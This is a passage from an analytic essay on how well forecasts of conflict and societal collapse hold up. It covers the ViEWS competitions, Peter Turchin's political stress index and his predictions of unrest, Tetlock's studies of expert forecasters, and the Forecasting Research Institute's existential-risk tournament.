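In the first of two ViEWS competitions, held in 2020–21, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Averaging guarantees some of that gain, because the squared error of the average of several forecasts can never be larger than the average of their squared errors.

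Teams in the second competition had to give probabilities instead of single numbers, because a forecast of ten expected deaths could hide a small chance of a thousand. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), 13 teams submitted 24 entries. They forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state from July 2024 to June 2025, before that period began.

The organisers also entered some simple rules. One, called Conflictology, takes a place's monthly death counts from the last 12 available months and treats each as equally likely to recur. In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of every team, for both countries and grid cells.

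Death tolls from almost the same period show why such a rule does well. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports the highest tolls in Ukraine (57,166), Israel and Palestine (17,427) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537), all of which were already at war when the period began.

By the end, a team from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich ranked first among the contributions at grid level. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) describe their entry in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. One part of the model estimates the chance that anyone will die in a cell in a given month, and another estimates how many will die if anyone does. If the chance is 3 per cent, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 possible outcomes have deaths and the other 970 have none.

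They also tested the model on 2018–2023, using only data available before each year. The table gives the competition's main score, where lower is better. This score extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers. For a forecast of zero everywhere, it equals the average number of deaths per cell per month.

| Year | Munich model | Always zero | Last observed level | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
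| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.386 | 0.192 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.930 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.457 | 1.142 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 9.750 | 0.524 |

The model beat all three rules every year. The no-change rule (the "last observed level" column) did worst every time and was far off in 2023. Its last data came from October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at its height, so it projected that level of fighting into 2023, but a peace agreement followed in early November.

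The model did less well when compared with always predicting zero. Its score was 10 to 13 per cent better in 2018–2020, but only 1.6 per cent better in 2021 and 0.9 per cent better in 2022. A good forecast would have mattered most in those last two years, which were by far the deadliest, with about 179,000 deaths in 2022 compared with 23,000 in 2018.

Mittermaier and colleagues argue that small differences in score can reflect large differences in quality, because fewer than 0.4 per cent of cells have any deaths in an average month. They support this with a simulation. Their argument is also supported by a second measure, which scores how much probability a model puts on the right range of deaths and gives less weight to the largest wars. The model beat "always zero" on this measure by 26 to 31 per cent every year, including 2021 and 2022. It seems good at predicting where people will be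 killed but poor at predicting how many will die in an exceptional war.

The model is also better at predicting where conflict will occur than when, a weakness it shares with other conflict models and the Task Force's. Past violence is often the only detailed, up-to-date information available, so these models are best at predicting more violence where there has already been some. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the model's possible outcomes for 2018 were zero deaths, but a significant number of people died. The models are weakest at predicting new conflicts in quiet places, which are the closest thing in these data to an unexpected collapse.

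PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) lists the British, German and Canadian governments as users of the forecasts, but notes that the ViEWS team rarely learns what they do with them. It is therefore impossible to say whether the warnings have prevented anything. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with ViEWS on a fund that would release money before conflict causes a food crisis, and on rules that would automatically use the forecasts in such decisions. To decide when the fund should release money, the FAO will have to decide how many false alarms it is willing to pay for.

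## Peter Turchin's forecast of instability around 2020

Conflict models such as ViEWS do best in places where fighting has already begun, but in 2010 Peter Turchin forecast growing unrest in rich democracies, where it had been declining for decades. In 2020, protests and riots spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and journalists rediscovered the forecast.

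Turchin was an ecologist before he turned to mathematical models of history, a field he calls cliodynamics. He left the Soviet Union in 1977, when it looked impregnable to him, and recalls in *A Chronicle of Revolution* that its end took him completely by surprise. Like Collins, he later applied a theory built on distant historical cases to a superpower of his own time.

### Goldstone's theory of revolutions

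Turchin used structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone set out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). The book's most detailed case is the English Civil War of the 1640s. Goldstone later worked on the Task Force model.

England's population had roughly doubled since the early sixteenth century. More people competed for work and land, so real wages fell, while many landowners and merchants grew rich. More families could afford to send their sons to university and seek a place for them at court or in the Church, but the number of good positions grew much more slowly. The Crown's income did not keep up with rising prices, so Charles I could not pay for an army without Parliament. By the time a revolt in Scotland forced him to call Parliament, the population was impoverished, the elite was divided and he had no money.

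In this theory, instability comes from three pressures: falling living standards, too many aspirants for elite positions (Turchin's "elite overproduction") and a weakening state. Its supporters consider rivalry within the elite the most important, because frustrated aspirants can organise and lead popular discontent. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compares revolutions to earthquakes. The pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but the trigger may be impossible to predict.

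### The political stress index

Goldstone combined the three pressures into a single number, the political stress index. Turchin's version for the modern United States is

stress index = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

and its three terms are

mass mobilisation potential = (1/w) × u × a

elite mobilisation potential = (1/ε) × (e/s)

state fiscal distress = (Y/G) × (1 − T)

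In the first term, w is the relative wage (a worker's wage divided by economic output per person), u is the share of people who live in cities, and a is the share aged 20 to 29. The term increases when the relative wage falls or either share rises.

In the second, ε is the average elite income divided by output per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the share of the population with government jobs, so e/s is the number of elite members per government job. In the third, Y/G is the national debt divided by annual output, and T is the share of people who trust the government.

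The model assumes that the elite divides up whatever output workers do not receive, so ε = (1 − wλ)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force and wλ is the workers' share of output. Substituting this into the second term gives

elite mobilisation potential = e² / (s × (1 − wλ))

The term squares the elite's share of the population because each additional member leaves less income for the others and also competes with them for office. If that share doubles and nothing else changes, the term quadruples.

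Suppose that over a few decades workers' share of output falls from 60 to 48 per cent, the elite grows from 2 to 3 per cent of the population, debt rises from 40 to 60 per cent of output, and the share of people who distrust the government rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

| Term | Calculation | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | 60 ÷ 48 | 1.25 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | (3 ÷ 2)² ÷ (52 ÷ 40) | 1.73 |
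| State fiscal distress | (60 ÷ 40) × (60 ÷ 40) | 2.25 |
| Stress index | 1.25 × 1.73 × 2.25 | 4.87 |

None of these quantities changed by more than half, but the index is almost five times as high. If the formula averaged the three terms instead of multiplying them, the index would have risen by only about 74 per cent. Multiplying makes sense if each pressure is much more dangerous in combination with the others. For example, a solvent government can buy off or suppress a hungry crowd, and rival politicians without followers usually pose little danger.

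It also makes the index very sensitive to any one term. American federal debt rose from a little over 60 per cent of output in 2007 to about 90 per cent in 2010, mainly because of the financial crisis. That increase in debt would raise the index by more than 40 per cent even if wages and the elite had not changed.

The three terms are less independent than they look. Turchin did not count the American elite. He calculated its size from wages, with the equation

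yearly change in e = μ × (w₀ − w) / w

where μ and w₀ are constants. Whenever the relative wage is below w₀, the calculated elite grows, on the reasoning that low wages leave more profit with which people can climb into it. This may be true, but it means that a long period of low wages raises both of the first two terms. The index therefore cannot confirm that America had too many aspirants, since the model assumes that low wages produce them.

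### What Turchin wrote in *Nature*

Turchin began collecting American data around 2006 because people at his talks kept asking where the United States was in its cycle. In early 2010, as he recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020), *Nature* asked several scientists to forecast the next decade. His results had scared him, and he submitted them to the journal.

The journal published his letter on 4 February 2010. His central claim was that "growing instability" was "likely" in western Europe and the United States over "the next decade". The heading used more cautious wording, that instability "may be a contributor in the coming decade". Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, written soon afterwards, quotes the American trends he listed: stagnating or declining real wages, a growing gap between rich and poor, too many young people with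 advanced degrees, and exploding public debt.

The letter did not include the model. Turchin published the details in 2013, so readers in 2010 could not check the calculation.

He has also described the timing in different ways. The 2020 assessment treats "the next decade" as 2010 to 2020, but in 2017 and again in 2026 he wrote that he had predicted instability during the 2020s. These descriptions are consistent if he meant that unrest would grow through the 2010s and peak around 2020, which is how Chan (2020) reports the forecast in *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem*. Still, a forecast is much easier to fulfill if the forecaster can choose between two decades once the results are known.

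### The 2020 assessment

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev finished the first version of their assessment in January 2020, before the pandemic reached the United States and before Floyd's death. They used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which a political scientist, Arthur Banks, started in 1968 and which covers more than 200 countries. They counted two kinds of event:

- anti-government demonstrations, which are peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people;
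- riots, which are violent demonstrations or clashes involving more than 100.

In the United States, demonstrations and riots were common in the late 1960s and then rare until 2010, after which their yearly numbers rose about tenfold. They also rose sharply after 2010 in France, Italy, Spain and Britain, where the earlier peak had come in the early 1980s. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because its reunification complicates the comparison. Using data that ended in 2018, they concluded that the forecast had been accurate. They also published their data and code.

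The unrest of the 2010s was milder than earlier unrest. In the United States, riots outnumbered peaceful demonstrations in the 1960s, but after 2010 there were about five demonstrations for every riot. In Britain, riots were about twice as common as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but demonstrations were much more common in the 2010s.

### How much the success is worth

Turchin deserves more credit than most of the forecasters described so far. He published the forecast in advance, named the countries and gave a period short enough to check. He also predicted more instability after riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country. A no-change rule would have failed. As Turchin and Korotayev point out, many commentators in 2010 thought that political violence in mature democracies was over.

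But unrest was so low in 2010 that it had more room to rise than to fall. American unemployment was close to 10 per cent, and the Greek debt crisis had just begun. Suppose that someone who knew only these facts would have put the chance of a rise at 50 per cent, and that Turchin's theory made it 90 per cent likely. The correct forecast would then multiply the odds that the theory is right by 1.8, which is useful but far from decisive.

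Turchin described "growing instability" as "likely" without giving a probability or a threshold for instability. If "likely" meant 70 per cent, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, but that score generously counts the forecast as correct when it was unclear what would have counted as a failure. A 50 per cent rise in demonstrations would also have fitted his words, and arguably so would a rise in riots alone.

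Turchin also graded his own forecast, and he chose the measure when he already knew roughly what had happened. I see no sign of manipulation, and demonstrations and riots are reasonable things to measure, but the result depends on a weak part of the data.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive against Turchin's database of American political violence. The broad trends agreed, but the comparison ended in 2010, before the rise they wanted to measure. The archive relies on newspapers, so more thorough or more searchable reporting could account for part of a sudden increase. A reader of Turchin's blog (2020) asked why the line was flat around 2003, the year of huge marches against the Iraq war, and suggested that a few very large protests might count for less than many small ones. Turchin replied only with a link to the source.

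The similar rise in unrest across countries is a bigger problem for the theory. Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain, and Korotayev and three colleagues published the British one only in 2017, seven years after the forecast. Nobody had calculated a stress index for France, Italy or Spain, where the rise looked much the same. Income inequality had grown far less in France than in the United States since 1980. Unrest also spread through the Arab countries in 2011, Brazil in 2013, and Chile and Hong Kong in 2019. Hong Kong's government had almost no debt, which would put its stress index close to zero under the American formula.

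Turchin and Korotayev can reply that each country needs its own version of the model, and they accept that the index leaves out influences from abroad, such as a jump in food prices or a revolution in a similar country. But those influences could explain why unrest rose in so many places at once. If a forecast is right about countries with very different conditions, it gives little evidence that the conditions in the model caused the unrest. To show that he could tell which countries were heading for unrest, Turchin would have had to name some that would stay calm.

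Turchin predicted instability, not collapse. The archive records revolutions and major government crises, but he and Korotayev left these out because they are too rare in mature democracies to analyse. Most of the increase they found was in peaceful protest, which can be common in a healthy democracy.

### Cycles, skipped peaks and missing controls

Turchin acknowledges that most historians reject the idea of cycles in history, but he finds two in the American record. One is a long wave of two or three centuries, which the stress index is meant to track. The other is a cycle of about 50 years, with peaks of violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He attributes the shorter cycle to generational change, because people who have lived through violence try to prevent more of it, while their grandchildren have no such memory.

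Critics noticed that there was no peak around 1820. Turchin answered in Live Science's *Will the US Really Experience a Violent Upheaval in 2020?* that wages and employment were excellent at the time, so the cycle skipped a peak. This is consistent with his theory, in which good conditions can suppress the shorter cycle. But without a peak in 1820, the evidence for a regular cycle is only three peaks and the two intervals between them.

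The cycle's timing is also loose. In December 2018, when the yellow-vest protesters rioted in Paris, Turchin wrote that the cycle had recurred with "eerie precision" 50 years after May 1968, but also that its length could vary from 40 to 60 years. A French peak could then fall anywhere between 2008 and 2028, a window that covers two-fifths of a 50-year cycle.

In their assessment, Turchin and Korotayev advise against predicting violence by counting the years since the last outbreak. They say the 2010 forecast came from the stress model alone, which would be a better method. But the Lexington Institute's account shows that Turchin also used the 50-year spikes in his letter to argue that another was due, so the forecast's success cannot be credited entirely to the model.

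Other critics call the theory deterministic. Turchin replies that he predicts risk factors and phases of strain rather than particular events, according to *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025). The biologist Michael Rose objects that such theories give little guidance about major events like the start of a war, because human creativity makes them unpredictable. In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* (2026), Turchin agrees that nobody can predict societies accurately far ahead, but he thinks people are fairly predictable. He attributes the difficulty to small differences in starting conditions, which grow until they change the outcome.

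A more damaging objection is that nearly all the historical evidence comes from crises. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty that researchers have studied with the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab uprising in Egypt. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, since he had used some of the same data to build the theory, but reply that most later studies brought in new data. Even so, without stable countries for comparison, which the Task Force had, it is impossible to tell how often wages fell, elites multiplied and debts grew without any breakdown.

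### A forecast with numbers

In January 2017, after several people challenged him to be more precise, Turchin did something very few forecasters of collapse have done. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he set two thresholds for the United States and wrote that if violence did not exceed them by 2025, the theory was wrong:

- more than 100 violent events in five years;
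- more than 5 deaths per million people in five years.

The figures refer to the database Turchin described in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012). It contains 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. An event now counts only if somebody dies. Turchin warned that the second measure was unstable because one very deadly attack can dominate it. He also warned that modern medicine saves many people who would have died a century ago.

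In February 2026, Turchin's *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* reported that the latest five-year total of events had just passed 100 and that his prediction was fulfilled. It did not mention the threshold for deaths, which required roughly 1,700 in five years for a population of about 335 million. That would be an average of 17 deaths for each of 100 events, but a white supremacist's attack on a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, among the deadliest of the period, killed ten. Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades* reports a narrower count of four deaths in 2025 from attacks that a Washington research centre classed as extreme right or extreme left. The deaths threshold was almost certainly missed by a wide margin, which counts against the theory under the rule Turchin set in 2017.

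The threshold Turchin did pass was less demanding than it looked. In a comment under the 2017 post, Mike Alexander estimated that rampage shootings alone already accounted for about 70 events per five years in the database. A rise from 70 to 100, or about 40 per cent, might have happened without any revolutionary pressure.

Turchin also found that individuals, not groups, now commit most of the violence. This fits awkwardly with his theory, which is about mass mobilisation and organised rivals within the elite. In 2017 he had distinguished crime between individuals from the group violence that his theory explains. He reasonably treats the change as an interesting new observation, but he had not predicted it.

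### *End Times* and the forecasts since

In *End Times* (2023), Turchin argues that the United States has entered the kind of crisis his theory describes. Since the 1970s, he writes, a "wealth pump" has moved income from workers to the rich, impoverishing the majority and producing more wealthy and highly educated people than there are positions of power. Some of those who miss out become a "counter-elite" and turn against the system. He reports that about three-quarters of past societies in this situation went through a revolution, a civil war or another violent breakdown of the state.

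That figure is close to a base rate, and would imply a 75 per cent chance for the United States. But it depends on which societies Turchin counts as having entered a crisis, and historians make that judgement knowing what happened next. If they overlook crises that subsided, the true share is lower. The book also sets no deadline.

Turchin's theory allows that a crisis may or may not end in collapse. In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (2025), he compares a society heading for crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley, which is very hard to stop. At the crisis point the valley opens out and the ball can go in many directions. The society's fate can likewise range from total collapse to a settlement without bloodshed. The theory may therefore help to forecast a crisis, but it is of little use for forecasting whether the society will collapse.

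Turchin's public statements have sometimes been firmer. A 2023 essay was titled "America Is Headed Toward Collapse". In 2024 he said that Western countries were in much more danger of a "macro-violence outbreak" than Russia (Fortune, 2024). In November 2025 an Austrian magazine quoted him as saying that the United States was in the middle of a revolution, with no calm expected soon. In October 2026, during riots in Paris, the French weekly *L'Express* headlined an interview with his prediction that Europe would disintegrate. Turchin's archive, *Work on Political Instability*, lists both interviews, along with a *Le Monde* article in which sociologists object that elite overproduction does not explain young people's anger. In the same article, Turchin says he opposes restricting access to universities.

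At the end of 2026, the evidence supports the forecast of continued instability. *The Return of Political Violence*, published by Liberal Currents, reports that the Capitol Police recorded nearly 15,000 threats against members of Congress in 2025, compared with about 900 in 2016. It also finds that violence remains far below the levels of the country's worst periods, but predicts that things will get worse before they improve. There has been no civil war, and the federal government still controls its territory. Whether there has been a revolution depends on what the word means, and Turchin did not define it in advance.

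Turchin's next project could provide a much better test. His team plans to build models for twelve more countries and publish a forecast for each, and in November 2026 he released an analysis of Chile. Twelve forecasts are still few, but if they include thresholds and some of them predict calm, other researchers will be able to count the false alarms.

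## Experts tested on border changes and global catastrophe

Twelve forecasts would still be very few compared with the more than 82,000 that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living made these forecasts about their own fields and other people's, mostly looking one to five years ahead.

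### Foxes, hedgehogs and chimps

A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government coming out of the next election weaker, about as strong or stronger. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock treated the ratings as probabilities. He compared their forecasts with those of an imaginary dart-throwing chimpanzee, which would give each outcome a one-in-three chance.

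The average expert in the book did slightly better than the chimp and also beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary by the blogger Jason Collins. People often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than the chimp, but Tetlock and colleagues have since pointed out that it did not show this.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in Cato Unbound in 2011 that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and years of experience made no difference to accuracy.

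The experts' accuracy did depend on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs explain everything with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas that sometimes conflict. Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than random guessing, and sometimes better than the simple rules, though not by much. The popular claim is therefore wrong about the average expert and overrates hedgehogs.

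An overconfident expert can score worse than the chimp despite knowing something useful. Suppose an expert can tell which of three outcomes happens half the time, while the other two each happen a quarter of the time. Forecasts of 50, 25 and 25 per cent would give an average Brier score of 0.21 per outcome, just better than the chimp's 0.22. Forecasts of 80, 10 and 10 per cent would give 0.25, which is worse than the chimp's score.

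Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. When events surprised them, they moved their opinions only 19 per cent as far as probability theory required, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Foxes moved theirs 59 per cent of the required distance. If the evidence should have cut confidence in a theory from 80 to 30 per cent, a typical fox would have ended at about 50 per cent and a typical hedgehog at about 70. In a longer review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins adds that the experts almost always calculated their odds as if their own view of the world were correct.

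The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", where the chimps stand for random guessing. Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, on which any expert would have beaten random guessing. Guessing was also made easier because someone who knew the subject had already divided the future into three plausible outcomes. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing, but it does not explain why foxes did better than hedgehogs, or why simple rules did better than the average expert.

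### Forty possible changes over 25 years

Tetlock could not tell from his main data whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead. In 1997, as a side project, he asked 34 forecasters about 40 possible secessions and border changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He could not grade the 25-year forecasts until 2022. Nine of the forecasters counted as specialists because they had written about secession, civil war or border disputes.

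Few of these changes would have been collapses, but secession ended the Soviet Union, and several of the forecasts described earlier were about countries breaking up. The list included countries that might lose territory to a secession, such as Canada, Spain, Nigeria and Iraq, and pairs of countries whose border might move, such as Russia and Ukraine. A secession counted only if at least one other country recognised it.

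By 2022, nine of the 40 changes (23 per cent) had happened, including the secession of South Sudan, Kosovo's break with Serbia and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. At least one of the nine that Tetlock and colleagues count, a secession from Ethiopia, is puzzling because Eritrea had become independent in 1993, four years before the forecasts.

The table gives the Brier scores. The no-change rule assigns every possible change a probability of zero, so its score equals the share of possible changes that happened. The base-rate rule assigns that share as the probability of every change.

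| Period | Changes that happened | Specialists | Others | No-change rule | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Average | 15% | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Specialists scored 0.097 on average and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Both groups beat both rules, which is impressive because nobody in 1997 could have known the base rates for the next 25 years. Their error was about a third lower than the base-rate rule's at five and ten years, but only slightly more than a tenth lower at 25 years.

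On average, the forecasts were too low for all three periods. At 25 years the shortfall was about three percentage points, although the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant. Specialists gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37 per cent, and the others gave them 41 per cent. Both groups gave the changes that did not happen an average of 14 per cent.

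If a probability above 50 per cent counts as an alarm, about three-quarters of the forecasters' alarms were right. But they raised an alarm for only about a third of the border changes that happened, leaving aside answers of exactly 50 per cent. The Task Force's model, by contrast, predicted most onsets, but most of its alarms were false. The comparison is rough because an alarm is more likely to be right when the event is common, and border changes were much more common in Tetlock's list than instability onsets are in a typical year.

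Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether a few disputed or narrowly decided cases had determined the result. They rescored the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, and as if the border between China and India had moved. The scores got slightly worse, but specialists still had no significant advantage.

### Why expertise helped with nuclear weapons

Specialists did much better at forecasting which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons. Tetlock had put this question to 13 people in 1988 and to the same 34 in 1997. Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. In forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not. The others gave 52 and 13 per cent.

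The specialists' advantage came mostly from better resolution. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and was most worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind building a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. This is plausible, since a bomb requires particular materials and equipment that inspectors can look for, while nobody has a comparable list for secession. But the specialists' success depends on only three countries, and Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". For example, most attentive newspaper readers could have predicted that Sweden would not build a bomb. The specialists still beat the others when the researchers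 looked only at the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, and people judged roughly one country a minute. Working this quickly may have hurt the border specialists most, because they had more knowledge to draw on, but the nuclear specialists did well under the same conditions.

Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who thought a risk was 3 per cent had to say zero, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zeros. Rounding 3 per cent down to zero hardly affects the Brier score, but the difference matters a great deal if the event would kill millions of people.

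In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. On average, nuclear specialists put the chance at 5 per cent within ten years and 11 per cent within 25, while the other forecasters said 13 and 18 per cent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists have the better (lower) score so far, 0.01 compared with 0.06. If one had occurred before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the next 50 and 100 years, about 30 and 40 per cent, so knowing which group had been more accurate on the shorter forecasts did not help with the longer ones.

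### The tournament on global catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked a larger group about threats to all of humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were among the most accurate.

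A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

These forecasts are about deaths rather than collapse. A society could keep its institutions after losing a tenth of its people, or its institutions could fail after far fewer deaths. But a disaster of that size would put governments everywhere under great strain, and the tournament is one of the few in which forecasters gave probabilities for anything comparable.

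The two groups argued for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. They disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about a future so distant that they didn't risk being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

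The medians also depend on who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common. More than half the experts dropped out.

The wording of questions about tiny risks can matter even more. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, since most had considered such questions before. But Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

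### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

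But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

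Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 per cent. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 and which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

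Older forecasts also suggest that trends are hard to beat. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. After Mullins removed a few outliers, forecasts based on numerical trends were right 49 per cent of the time and those based on expert opinion 17 per cent. Random guesses would have been right 21 per cent of the time. Economic forecasts were the least accurate of any subject, at about 18 per cent.

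Nearly all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 report, so the comparison may reflect the accuracy of that report more than that of experts in general. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but the test could detect only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored below a guess and still passed because the difference could have been due to chance.

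Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were right about as often as those for ten, but the study's 30 per cent margin allowed longer forecasts a bigger error in years. Mullins could check only three forecasts from *The Limits to Growth*, one of the documents in the study, and two of them were right.

### Whether a good short-range record helps

The institute's most important result for forecasts of collapse is that participants' short-range accuracy had almost no connection with their views on long-range risk. The most accurate participants were as likely as the least accurate to expect a catastrophe by 2100.

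People deciding whether to believe the experts' 20 per cent or the superforecasters' 9 per cent cannot wait until 2100, and the next few years will provide little evidence. If the risk is the same every year, the two forecasts imply yearly risks of about 0.29 and 0.12 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would then raise the odds in favour of the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.02.

Researchers had therefore hoped to judge long-range forecasters by their short-range records. If the people who were right about 2024 had mostly given low risks for 2100, there would have been reason to worry less. As it is, a good short-range record does not show which of the two forecasts to believe. The same problem applies to anyone who cites a few successful predictions as a reason to trust a forecast of collapse decades away.

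Skill may still matter at long range despite this result, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill poorly, which pushes any correlation towards zero even if a real one exists. Most of the questions were about technology or unlikely events, and skill at those may not carry over to judging whether a society will break down. In Tetlock's nuclear study, the specialists who led at five years still led at 25, so a record on the same kind of question may be a better guide to long-range accuracy.

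People with opposite views of the long run often expect the same near future. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so checking those indicators could not show which side was right. World3's four runs posed the same problem because they matched the past about equally well and then diverged. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good early indicators of such risks are hard to find.

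The next set of questions will resolve in 2030. The results will help decide between high and low forecasts of catastrophe only if the two sides gave clearly different answers for that year.

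## Why a convincing theory of collapse can predict badly

Several of the failed forecasts were based on a sound diagnosis, and some of the better ones on reasoning that later proved wrong. The last column of the table shows how well each explanation held up, separately from the date.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Was the mechanism right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism breaks down (Grossman) | none | has not happened | unproven |
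| Capitalism and communism fall (Batra) | 2000 | only communism fell, and not everywhere | no |
| Population becomes infinite (von Foerster) | November 2026 | about 8.3 billion people | no |
| Hundreds of millions starve (Ehrlich) | 1970s, later 1980s | a few million famine deaths | mostly no |
| World industry declines (World3's standard run) | from about 2015 | still growing | barely tested |
| Soviet Union breaks up (Amalrik) | 1980–85 | 1991 | partly, but no war with China |
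| Soviet Union breaks up (Todd) | 1986–2006 | 1991 | largely |
| Soviet Union breaks up (Collins) | about 2010–30 | 1991 | disputed |
| Chinese Communist Party falls (Chang) | 2011 | still governs | right about the banks, wrong about the effect |
| North Korea collapses (the CIA's panel) | about 2002 | survives | right about the economy, wrong about the regime |
| Greece leaves the euro (Citigroup) | early 2014 | stayed | right about the danger, wrong about the rescue |
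| Unrest grows in America (Turchin) | around 2020 | it grew | plausible but unproven |

Chang, the CIA's panel and Citigroup's economists all saw a real weakness and still got the outcome wrong. Amalrik got the outcome right to within six years, but he expected it to result from a war that never happened. Someone explaining a past collapse knows how it ended and can pick out the causes that fit, while a forecaster also has to know how strong each cause is, what is working against it and how long it will take.

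### Tainter's diminishing returns

Joseph Tainter, whose definition of collapse most later scholars start from, also had a theory of why societies collapse. He argued that they solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and irrigation works, all of which take resources. Societies tend to use the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) quotes Tainter's central claim that "higher amounts of this investment will yield smaller increments of return". Eventually a society has little left to deal with an invasion or a drought, and many of its people may be better off in smaller, simpler units.

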